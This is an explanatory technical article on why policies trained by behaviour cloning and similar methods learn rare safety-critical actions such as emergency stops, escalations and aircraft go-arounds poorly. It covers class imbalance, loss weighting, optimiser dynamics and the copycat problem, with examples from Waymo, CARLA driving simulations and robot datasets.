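# Rare safety-critical behaviours in training data: why models learn refusals, escalations and emergency stops poorly

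## What are rare safety-critical behaviours, and why do demonstrations contain so few of them?

A rare safety-critical behaviour is an action that a person or machine seldom needs to take, but failing to take it when needed can cause serious harm. Examples include emergency stops, refusals to help with something dangerous, and escalations, which means handing a decision to a human or to a higher level of care instead of acting alone. Many AI systems learn by copying records of what people did, or from people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Ordinary actions vastly outnumber critical ones in such records, so a system can copy the ordinary ones almost perfectly and still learn the critical ones badly.

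*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo, coming towards the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by before the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car, and nobody crashed.

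The action that mattered here was staying stopped. The car had stopped and escalated to a human, but the human gave the wrong answer. Scarce training data may have had nothing to do with it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo attributed earlier incidents of this type to a feature that keeps its cars from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had begun to malfunction after a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that the regulator has since opened a query into whether that remedy was adequate, and that most of the incidents under review happened after November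 2025. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account, so the case illustrates the kind of action at issue but provides little evidence about why a system fails to take it.

### Demonstrations, policies and preferences

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person or an expert system acting, which serves as a model to copy. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, treat it as a sequence of pairs $(s, a)$. The state $s$ is the situation at one moment, for instance a camera image and the positions of a robot's joints, and $a$ is the action the demonstrator took in it. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. In symbols, training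 looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator really took. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 everywhere, and it grows as the probability falls. The average runs over all the pairs, and each pair counts the same. Developers of language models apply the same method to text and tool use when they train a model further on example responses, and they call it supervised fine-tuning.

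Preference data instead record which of two or more responses to the same situation a judge considers better. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Waymo, includes something close to this for driving. Experts scored three possible five-second paths for a car at the same moment, giving each a score from 0 to 10. For a language model, the responses are usually answers to the same request. Developers often use such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores new responses.

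Two statistical terms describe how uneven all these records are. The base rate of an event or action is the share of all cases in which it occurs. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, a base rate of about one in 760,000. Class imbalance is a large difference in how often labels or actions occur in a dataset. A dataset of flights labelled "accident" or "no accident" would be extremely imbalanced.

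### Three kinds of rarity

An action can be rare in the data because the dangerous situation is rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a scooter falling in front of a car. Any competent driver brakes or swerves, and would do so every time, but few drivers ever meet a falling scooter. (By the team's count, difficult scenes of every sort make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving logs.)

Sometimes, though, the situation is common but the action is rarely right. Every flight ends with an approach to a runway, and on any approach the crew can do a go-around, which means breaking off, climbing away and trying again. Under airline procedures, crews should go around when the approach is unstable, meaning that speed, flight path or rate of descent is outside set limits late in the descent. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project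 Final Report* (2017), around 96% of approaches are stable, so by this criterion a go-around is right on about one approach in 25.

The same figures also show a different kind of rarity, in which the action was right but the people in charge seldom took it. Only around 3% of the unstable approaches ended in a go-around. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) puts the share at 3% to 5%. At the Foundation's percentages, 100,000 recorded approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, of which 120 would end in a go-around and 3,880 in a landing. A policy cloned from these records would be trained on about 32 landings for every go-around in the cases where the procedure is to go around. Some of those landings may have been correct, since a captain may continue if a specific hazard makes going around the greater risk, but AIN's columnist thinks such cases are very few.

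Tesla ran into this problem when it trained version 12 of its driving software on video of human drivers, without writing any code about stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live-streamed drive during which the head of Tesla's autopilot software said that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop at the signs. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company had specially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. At one intersection on that drive, the car still slowed without stopping and rolled over the painted line.

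Stopping for school buses may be another example. In one day of the 2025–2026 school year, 101,334 American bus drivers reported 56,024 vehicles passing them illegally, according to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026). The survey did not count the drivers who stopped, so it doesn't show how often drivers fail to stop. But five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles, and a system that copied their drivers would have learned to pass the bus too.

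The distinction matters when deciding whether to collect more data. If falling scooters are rare, ten times as much driving should bring roughly ten times as many examples of the right response. Ten times as many approaches would also bring ten times as many go-arounds, but the number of approaches that didn't need one would grow just as much, so the proportion would stay the same. In that case the learner needs information that separates the two, such as the aircraft's speed and rate of descent. Where demonstrators leave out the safety-critical action, more records of the same people mostly repeat the omission, and a policy that copies them faithfully learns the wrong action.

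### Why the records are thin

The most obvious reason is that hazards are rare, and they become rarer in well-run activities. According to IATA, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. As an industry becomes safer, people and machines have fewer examples of emergencies to learn from.

Skilled people also avoid trouble before it becomes an emergency. *Personality Traits and Beliefs About Peers' On-Road Behaviors*, a study of teenage moped riders, summarises three experiments in which participants looked for hazards in clips of road scenes. Experienced drivers predicted the hazards more accurately than novices did. Presumably, a driver who sees early that a child may run into the road will ease off the accelerator and never need to make an emergency stop, so the recording will show only gentle slowing. However, *Learning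 to Drive Safely*, a review of driver training, describes a study of 42 newly licensed drivers in which some never improved over 18 months. About a third had many crashes and near-crashes for around six months, after which their rate fell rapidly to about that of the safest third, while the rate for another third stayed high throughout. Still, a developer who picks the best drivers as demonstrators, which is sensible for nearly every other purpose, is probably also picking those who make the fewest emergency stops.

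Demonstrations also contain few safety-critical behaviours because of what teams choose to record. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts by a robot take time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Few teams will stage a dangerous failure just to record the recovery. Robot operators normally try to complete a task. In the protocol of *mimic-one* (2025), a project on robot hands, they begin by trying to perform the entire task successfully in every episode. Datasets for language-model agents likewise consist largely of harmless tasks.

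Finally, much of what does go wrong never reaches the training set. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that most datasets are strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, with failed and near-failed attempts frequently discarded or only coarsely labelled. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark with 4,500 demonstrations, makes this filtering an explicit rule. A scripted expert performs each task, and the team keeps an episode only if the robot's arms touch neither themselves nor each other and the episode earns full marks from the same scorer that later tests the policies. The team discards and re-records the rest. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) shows how much such records can differ from what happens in use. All 600 of its human demonstrations are labelled "successful", but when trained policies attempted the tasks,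 2,288 of 3,118 episodes (73.4%) were failures.

Filters of this sort can remove a correct stop along with the mistakes. *Visible Touch* (2026), a study of touch sensing, accepted a demonstration only if the operator closed the gripper at least once and the robot was unpaused for at least five control steps. The team rejected three of the 400 demonstrations it collected. In all three, the operator had paused the robot for a long set-up and never moved it. Nothing suggests that those pauses were related to safety, and the rule makes sense for a study of grasping. But it would also reject a demonstration in which the operator saw something wrong and rightly declined to move the robot.

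Some teams keep failed demonstrations. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) retained the episodes in which its automated demonstrator failed, 101 out of 2,000 in one dataset. Such episodes are of limited help because they usually show the mistake but not the stop that would have prevented it. Other teams deliberately record corrections. The mimic-one protocol places the robot in a failure state before recording starts, so the operator has to demonstrate the way out. *EgoGuide* (2026) adds partial demonstrations that begin midway through a task, which makes recoveries more frequent than in start-to-finish recording.

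### A worked example

Suppose a demonstrator operates a vehicle or a robot while a recorder stores 100,000 frames, each with one observation and one action. The demonstrator makes an emergency stop in 100 of them, so the base rate of stopping is 0.1%. All 100 are among 1,000 frames that look alike to the model. Perhaps the camera image is much the same in each, and the demonstrator stopped because of a sound that the system does not record. A stop is never right in the other 99,000 frames, and the chance that it is right in a lookalike frame is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

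A policy that never stops is right in 99,900 of 100,000 frames, or 99.9%, but it misses all 100 frames that needed a stop. A miss is a failure to take the rare action when it was needed. A policy that stops in all 1,000 lookalike frames has no misses, but it raises 900 false alarms, which are stops that nobody needed. It is right in 99.1% of frames, so its plain accuracy is lower than that of the policy that never stops.

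The example understates the problem because it assumes that the demonstrator stopped whenever a stop was right and treats every frame as a separate decision. The Visible Touch recordings run at ten frames a second. At that rate, 100,000 frames last under three hours, and all 100 stop frames could come from a single ten-second event.

The policy that never stops is a bad one if missing a stop does serious harm, but many rare actions are harmless to miss. Parekh and colleagues describe a robot that sees many demonstrations of opening a drawer and very few of moving a slider, and so may fail to move the slider. Someone can then move it by hand. If the 100 stops in the example were equally harmless to miss, 99.9% would be a fair description of the policy. From here on, "rare action" means one that is also harmful to omit.

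*Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. Yet many such approaches end in an uneventful landing, and the notice warns that crews and airlines can misread this as evidence that the safety margin was acceptable. A data collector who keeps every episode that ends well would make the same mistake and include those landings as good examples to copy.

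## Why does ordinary training neglect an action that is rare in the data?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the recorded examples, so a policy can do badly on a behaviour that is rare in the data while barely raising that average. Whether it does badly depends on how many examples there are, how large the model is, how long it trains and whether its inputs reveal when to act. A policy may also never make an emergency stop even if it has learned everything the data can teach about them.

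### The loss as a sum over behaviours

Parekh and colleagues split the demonstrator's policy into $k$ behaviours $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, each of which applies in its own region of situations, such as "the block is on the left" or "the block is on the right". Let $\rho_i$ be the share of the recorded pairs that belongs to behaviour $i$. The behaviour-cloning loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i \, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

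where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the part of the data that shows behaviour $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's predicted probabilities are from the demonstrator's, and it is zero if they match. (This form of the loss leaves out a constant, the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which no policy can reduce.) If emergency manoeuvres make up 0.1% of the pairs, an error on them adds only a thousandth of its size to the total.

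The team derives two results from this sum. One is a proposition about a deliberately simple policy with a single parameter $\theta$. In a situation described by the number $s$, the policy draws its action from a normal distribution centred on $\theta s$, and the demonstrator's behaviour $i$ does the same with its own parameter $\theta_i$. If situations have the same average size in every region, the loss is lowest at

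$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i \, \theta_i .$$

The learned parameter is thus the average of the demonstrator's parameters, weighted by frequency. Suppose the demonstrator steers right ($\theta_i = 1$) in 95% of the data and left ($\theta_i = -1$) in the other 5%. The policy learns $\theta = 0.9$ and applies it everywhere, so it steers right just as hard where the demonstrator steered left as it does elsewhere.

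The other result is a bound that holds for neural networks too. Write $e_i$ for the policy's average error on behaviour $i$, the quantity that $\rho_i$ multiplies in the sum above. No behaviour's error can be negative, so in the worst case the whole loss comes from one behaviour, and therefore

$$e_i \le \mathcal{L}_{BC} / \rho_i .$$

If the total loss is 0.001, the error can be at most 0.002 on a behaviour that makes up half the data, but as large as 1 on a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of it.

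Neither result shows that a low weight causes errors on a rare behaviour. The proposition assumes that one parameter must serve regions that need different values. Because the regions don't overlap, a more flexible policy could use the right value in each, which would make every term in the sum zero, however small the region's share. With unlimited data, such a policy would learn the right action even in regions that rarely came up. The bound describes only the worst performance on the rare behaviour that a low total loss allows, and it shrinks to zero along with that loss. The weighting therefore explains why errors on a rare behaviour add little to the total loss, but something else has to cause them.

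### What recognising a stop is worth

The 100,000 frames from the earlier example show how little these errors can add to the loss. The demonstrator stopped in 100 frames, all among 1,000 that the model cannot tell apart. The loss here covers only the prediction of "stop" or "continue" and is measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

A policy that has learned only the base rate predicts a stop with probability 0.1% in every frame. Its loss per frame is

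$$-(0.001 \ln 0.001 + 0.999 \ln 0.999) \approx 0.00791 \text{ nats}.$$

The best possible policy recognises the lookalike frames, predicts 10% in those and 0% elsewhere. It has no loss in the other 99,000 frames, so its average is

$$0.01 \times -(0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.9 \ln 0.9) \approx 0.00325 \text{ nats}.$$

Learning everything about when to stop therefore lowers the loss by only 0.00466 nats per frame. If the same policy also predicts steering, at a loss of 1 nat per frame, then cutting the steering loss by half a percent lowers the total slightly more, by 0.005 nats, even though safety depends on learning when to stop.

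The bound is fairly close to the actual error here. The policy that always predicts the base rate has a total error of 0.00466 nats. The lookalike frames make up 1% of the data, so its error in those frames can be at most 0.47 nats. Its actual error is 0.37 nats in those frames and 0.001 nats in the others.

### Too few examples, or too small a share?

Parekh and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations from an expert policy. In one experiment, the arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset held 21 demonstrations for each position, while the imbalanced ones held 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In another, the arm had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a slider if it was off. These datasets held either 15 demonstrations of each task or 10 of one and 20 of the other.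 The team trained ten policies on each dataset and gave each policy 100 attempts.

Success on the underrepresented behaviour fell in all five comparisons, and every drop was statistically significant. The $t$ statistics, which compare the size of a drop with the variation between training runs, were −2.6 for the block on the left, −2.3 for the block in the middle, −2.9 for the block on the right, −3.7 for the slider and −6.7 for the drawer. These drops occurred even though the imbalance was mild. The rarer behaviour made up 14% of the demonstrations in the first experiment and a third in the second, whereas stops made up 0.1% of the frames in the worked example.

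The paper presents these results as support for its proposition. But the experiments kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, so whenever a behaviour's share fell, its number of examples fell too. A policy that has seen 9 demonstrations of a reach may fail because 9 are too few, whatever else is in the dataset.

A larger experiment suggests that the number of demonstrations often matters more. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on ten simulated tasks, first with 38 to 47 demonstrations of each and then with 5 to 46. Cutting the demonstrations of putting a bowl on a cabinet from 47 to 8 lowered success at that task from 52% to zero. For putting a can of soup in a basket, success fell from 69% to 14% when the demonstrations were cut from 47 to 11. The effect was uneven, though. Success at pushing a plate fell only from 29% to 26% when its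 demonstrations were cut from 39 to 9.

One task kept all 46 of its demonstrations while the other tasks had theirs reduced, so its share of the data rose from 11% to 30%. The policy's success at this task still fell from 79% to 57%, presumably because demonstrations of the other tasks had been teaching skills that it also needs. Showing the scarce demonstrations more often during training barely helped either. Average success was 26.5% without the extra showings and between 25.1% and 27.1% with them.

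The missing demonstrations might have helped most with reaching the object. For the seven scarcest tasks, the risk of failing was four times as high as with the full dataset while the arm was approaching the object, and 1.6 times as high once the arm had reached it. A few demonstrations cover only a few object positions, and repeating them adds no new ones. This problem is probably worse for emergency stops, since 100 stop frames from one event amount to little more than a single example.

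However, a small share of the data can hurt learning even when the number of rare examples stays the same. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, trained an image classifier on five or six pictures of each rare class and varied only the number of pictures of common classes. When the common classes had 1,000 times as many pictures as the rare ones, the classifier did worse on new pictures of the rare classes.

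The explanation is an effect the team calls minority collapse, which they predicted from a simplified model of a network's last layer and then observed in real networks. That layer has a set of weights for each class. As the imbalance between common and rare classes grows, the weights for the rare classes become more alike, and beyond a certain finite ratio they are identical. The network then gives every rare class the same probability, whatever the picture shows.

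Collapse makes the rare classes indistinguishable from one another, but not necessarily from the common ones. A driving policy with several rare actions, such as braking hard, swerving and calling a human, might still detect an unusual situation but be unable to tell which of the three to take. If there is only one rare action, there is no other rare class for it to merge with.

### Competition for capacity

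Minority collapse depends on weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that limits what a network can express. When a network cannot fit every example, fitting the common kinds lowers the average loss most.

A model's size also limits what it learns from rare data, and the effect can be abrupt. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained small language models on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. Longer training didn't help below the threshold. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

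Their explanation treats the model as a knapsack with limited room, filled with whatever lowers the average loss most. Learning a biography lowers that loss in proportion to how often the biography comes up. Below the threshold, using any unit of capacity for web text lowers the loss more, so the model learns no biographies at all. In a larger model, additional capacity for web text lowers the loss less, so the threshold falls as models grow.

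These thresholds don't directly carry over to emergency stops. A rule like "stop when a child is in the road" probably takes far less capacity to learn than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, once a model can recognise a child. However, the team found the same kind of jump when it tested whether models could calculate the slope of a line between two points, which is a single skill rather than a list of facts. A small model that has to run on a vehicle's own computer could plausibly fail to learn a rare skill for this reason, while a much larger one trained on the same data would learn it.

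### Slow learning and early stopping

Even a model with enough capacity may learn the rare action late. Gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, changes the parameters at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is a sum over behaviours, weighted by their share of the data. This direction is weighted in the same way, so a rare behaviour has little influence on it. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022), Anand and colleagues noticed in 1993 that the rare class contributes a smaller gradient.

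Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a toy problem. Each class $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the data and its own parameter $w_k$, which should end up at zero. With step size $\alpha$, after $t$ steps the parameter is

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha \pi_k)^t \, w_k^{(0)}.$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the error on a class with half the data halves at every step, while the error on a class with 0.1% of the data takes 693 steps to halve. Larger steps don't solve this, because they soon make training unstable on the common classes. For a simple linear classifier, the loss on a class provably falls roughly as $1/(\pi_k t)$, so the time needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the class's share of the data.

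They saw the same pattern in a language model, where the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). When they trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles with gradient descent, the model made little or no progress on the least common tokens. With Adam, another training method, it improved on all of them. Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's own gradient, so even a parameter with small gradients keeps changing.

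Uncommon tokens together make up much of ordinary text, so a language model's slow progress on them shows up in the average loss. The authors note that slow progress on the rare class hardly shows when there are only two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1. An emergency stop is more like the two-class case, and a developer who watches the average loss would get little warning that the model is learning it slowly.

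Adam or a close variant has long been the usual choice for training language models, so the worst of this problem is in the past. But Adam scales its steps for each parameter, not for each behaviour, so common behaviours can still dominate rare ones that rely on the same parameters. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a one-layer model. Adam learns frequent and infrequent facts evenly if their internal representations use separate coordinates, but it can learn them very unevenly if the coordinates overlap.

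The team also trained a language model on facts about more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned facts about the people who appeared least poorly with gradient descent, better with Adam, and better still with Muon, a newer method that gives equal strength to the independent directions in each update. In simulations for *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), Muon again reduced the imbalance, whereas AdamW, a common variant of Adam, oscillated and did not learn the groups evenly.

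Accuracy on rare classes can fall before it rises. In the experiments in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), accuracy on rare examples dropped to 0% early in training because the networks assigned nearly everything to the common class. Later, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly.

How much later a network learns a rare class depends on more than the class's share of the data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ten classes of images and cut one class to 50 images, about 0.1% of the total. One network, ResNet-18, got almost none of those 50 training images right for about 60 epochs, or passes through the data. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, it needed another 292% of the training time already spent to reach 90% on the rare class. Across seven networks, this extra training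 ranged from 145% for the largest to 450% for the smallest, and training with AdamW instead gave a similar pattern. On two other datasets, where the rare group made up about 3%, the extra training was 45% for satellite images and 416% for census records.

It is easy to stop training too soon. According to the theory, when one group is very small, the best parameters for the whole dataset lie close to the best parameters for the majority alone, and the gradients there are tiny. In one experiment, the two sets of parameters differed by only 0.6%, but moving from one to the other took 469 epochs. A developer who stops when the loss levels off may therefore end up with a model fitted to the majority.

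If training continues, the rare class may catch up completely. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two classes of handwritten digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network could separate the two common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other at step 183. In their mathematical model, the delay grows only with the square root of the imbalance, and the final fit to the training data is the same as if training had given rare examples more weight from the start.

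This is compatible with minority collapse because the two models make different assumptions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave out weight decay and assume that the network has room to fit every label, while Fang and colleagues constrain the weights. Rarity therefore only delays learning in a network with enough room, but can prevent it if the weights are constrained. Even after a network has memorised 50 training images, or one ten-second stop, it can still fail on the fifty-first image or the second emergency.

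### Learning the odds and still never stopping

In the worked example, a system can miss stops even if the policy's predictions are correct. The best possible policy gives stopping a 10% probability and continuing a 90% probability in each lookalike frame. A system that always takes the most likely action therefore continues every time and misses all 100 stops.

Other common ways of turning predictions into actions don't do much better. If the system picks actions at random according to their predicted probabilities, it will stop in about 100 of the 1,000 lookalike frames. But it can't distinguish the frames that need a stop from the rest, so on average it catches only 10 of the 100 that need one. If the policy instead outputs a braking force and is trained on squared error, it will learn the average of full braking and none, which is a tenth of full braking in every lookalike frame.

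A policy can miss rare stops through a failure of learning, where its predicted probabilities are wrong. For example, it may give a stop 0.1% in the lookalike frames because it can't distinguish them from the rest. It can also miss them through a failure of decision, where the probabilities are right but the rule that turns them into actions ignores how much worse a missed stop is than a needless one. A developer can tell which failure has occurred by checking the predictions in frames where the demonstrator stopped. More examples, a larger model or longer training may fix a failure of learning, but they wouldn't change a prediction of 10% in the lookalike frames, which is correct given what the camera shows. The developer could instead have the system stop at a lower predicted probability, or add a microphone to help it tell apart frames that look the same.

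Crews broke off only about 3% of unstable approaches, so a policy that learned perfectly from their records would predict a go-around with a probability of about 3% on such an approach, and land. That prediction accurately reflects what crews do, but it is weak evidence of how often going around would have been right. Setting a lower probability threshold for going around might still produce the correct action, but the developer couldn't read the prediction as the chance that a go-around is needed.

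## Why do cars and robots trained by imitation miss the moment to stop?

Cars and robots act many times a second, and the right action is nearly always the same as the one before. A policy can therefore predict a demonstrator's actions almost perfectly by repeating the last one. It fails only in the few frames where the demonstrator reacted to something, which include the start of every stop. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin et al., 2021) examines this fault, known as the copycat problem, and proposes a remedy.

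### How repeating the last action fails

In their main example, from the driving simulator CARLA, a car waits at a red light and the demonstrator presses the throttle when the light turns green. Suppose the recording has 300 frames of waiting, followed by frames of the car driving off. A policy that ignores the camera and repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the light changes. It is right again in the next frame, because the previous action in the recording is now the demonstrator pressing the throttle. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own, which was to wait, so the car never moves.

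An emergency stop has the same problem in reverse. In the earlier example of 100,000 frames, suppose that all 100 stop frames come from a single ten-second event. A copycat policy is wrong only in the first stop frame and the first frame after the stop. It is right in 99.998% of all frames and in 99 of the 100 stop frames, but on the road it would never begin to brake. Its predictions would look nearly perfect even to a developer who checked only the stop frames, so the developer has to check the first frame of each stop separately to catch the fault.

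A policy doesn't need a record of past actions to behave like this. Two or more successive camera images show how the car has been moving, and Wen and colleagues note that policies commonly learn to infer the previous action from them. This explains why a policy that receives several recent images often predicts the demonstrator's actions better than one that receives only the current image, but drives worse. That result had puzzled researchers for more than 15 years, because a driver needs some memory, for instance to judge how fast another car is approaching, and so the extra images should help.

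Giving the policy a speed reading can have a similar effect. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues described cars that stopped and then failed to set off again, which they called the inertia problem. In the demonstrations, a car that is standing still in one frame is almost always standing still in the next, so a policy can learn to link low speed with not accelerating. They also trained the policy to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely more on the scene. Wen and colleagues included this extra task in all their CARLA experiments, but the copycat problem persisted.

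### When training prefers the copycat

Wen and colleagues give a condition for when the problem should appear. Call a frame a changepoint if past actions alone don't predict the demonstrator's action there, and let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of such frames. For simplicity, suppose the copycat's squared error is 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere. Its average squared error on the demonstrations is then $\epsilon_{CP}$.

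Now take the policy that would drive best, with parameters $\theta^{R*}$. It won't match the demonstrations perfectly either. The recorded actions contain noise, the network may be unable to represent the demonstrator's rule exactly, and good driving doesn't require pressing the pedal exactly as hard as the demonstrator did. Training prefers the copycat if

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP},$$

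where the left side is the best driver's average squared error on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If changepoints make up 1% of the frames and the best driver's average squared error is 0.02, the copycat has half the loss.

Recording more driving of the same kind doesn't help, because the share of changepoints, the moments when the driver's action changes, stays the same. Testing on demonstrations held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because a copycat model, which repeats the previous action, predicts those just as well. Long, uneventful recordings are probably worse than eventful ones, because a smaller share of their frames are changepoints. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that about 69% of frames in CARLA100, a widely used set of 100 hours of simulated driving, show almost no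 change from the previous action and only 9% show a large one.

Most of those large changes are presumably ordinary turns, starts and stops at lights. A policy could learn to react to these and still keep driving when a child runs into the road, because the start of an emergency stop is only a tiny part of $\epsilon_{CP}$.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous. It compares the copycat only with the best driver, and a third policy might drive well and have a lower loss than the copycat.

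### Giving the changepoints more weight

If cars and robots miss the moment to stop because changepoints are too small a share of the data, a developer can use a three-step method to make changepoints count for more in training.

1. Train a small network $\psi$ to predict each action from the preceding actions alone, without any images. This is a deliberate copycat.
2. Measure its squared error at every frame, $\mathrm{APE}_t = (\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t)^2$. The error is high where the demonstrator did something that the past actions didn't predict.
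3. Train the real policy on the images, multiplying the loss at each frame by a weight that rises with $\mathrm{APE}_t$.

In CARLA, the team gave each frame in the 10% with the highest errors five times the weight of each remaining frame. This raised their share of the total weight from 10% to about 36%. The first two steps took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset, and nobody had to label which frames mattered.

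The team trained three policies with each method and tested each policy three times on a set of 100 drives in CARLA's densest traffic. They repeated the experiment without giving the policies the car's speed, so the policies had to infer it from past images. The table gives the average share of drives completed and the average number of collisions.

| Policy | Completed, speed given | Collisions | Completed, speed withheld | Collisions |
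|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 48 | 9.2% | 85 |
| Recent images | 33.0% | 52 | 25.7% | 61 |
| Recent images, changepoints weighted | 43.4% | 43 | 36.8% | 45 |
| Recent images, rare kinds of action weighted | 20.3% | 26 | 14.7% | 25 |

When the policy was given the car's speed, adding past images made it drive worse, and the weights only brought it back to the level of the policy with a single image. Wen and colleagues think this is because the speed reading already supplied most of what the past images could. When they withheld the speed, the policy needed memory, and the weights raised completed drives from 25.7% to 36.8%. The weighted policy also beat one trained with 120,000 extra labels from the expert, which completed 35.2% and 28.3% of drives. Even the best policy failed more than half the time.

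The last row shows that the choice of which frames get extra weight matters. For this comparison, the team sorted actions into six groups, such as turning left or slowing down, and gave more weight to frames from small groups. This standard remedy for class imbalance did worse than no weighting at all. (The low collision counts don't show safer driving, since these policies drove slowly and covered less distance.) The copycat's errors identify the start of each stop, whereas weighting a whole group of braking frames emphasises the long middle, where repeating the last action is already correct.

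Average loss was a poor guide to which policy drove best. With the speed given, the unweighted policy with recent images had the lowest error on held-out demonstrations (0.0140, compared with 0.0146 for the single-image policy and 0.0154 for the weighted one), but it completed the fewest drives. The order was reversed at the changepoints, where the weighted policy had an error of 0.037, the single-image policy 0.042 and the unweighted policy 0.048.

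One result fits the condition less well. With the speed withheld, the weighted policy had a lower error than the ordinarily trained one, both on ordinary frames and at changepoints. Its unweighted error on the training data was also lower, at 0.0167 against 0.0217. Ordinary training had therefore settled on a copycat-like policy although a better one was available by the same measure. Wen and colleagues found this surprising and suspect that the optimisation gets stuck on a shortcut. If so, the weights help partly by steering training away from an easy early solution, and the problem can arise even where the condition doesn't hold.

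The weights have to be moderate. Changing the factor of five to four or six made little difference, but with much larger weights the policy learned ordinary driving poorly and sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. The method could also make the policy worse if the recordings are noisy, because a random twitch of the demonstrator's hand is as hard to predict from past actions as a real reaction and would get the same extra weight. Wen and colleagues didn't have this problem, but their demonstrator in CARLA was a program rather than a person.

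Weighting also improved the scores of all three simulated robots tested, which hop, run or walk. The hopper's score, for example, rose from 740 to 951. These results show that the copycat problem extends beyond cars, but the robots never need to stop for anything, so the tests didn't measure how often a robot misses an emergency stop.

### What later work found

A year later, Chuang and colleagues changed the network instead of the weights, splitting it into two parts. The first part receives the recent images and learns to predict only the change in the action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, so retaining the previous action itself is of little use. The second part combines the first part's output with the current image and chooses the action. The team also blocked the second part's training signal from reaching the first, because the shortcut could otherwise have returned.

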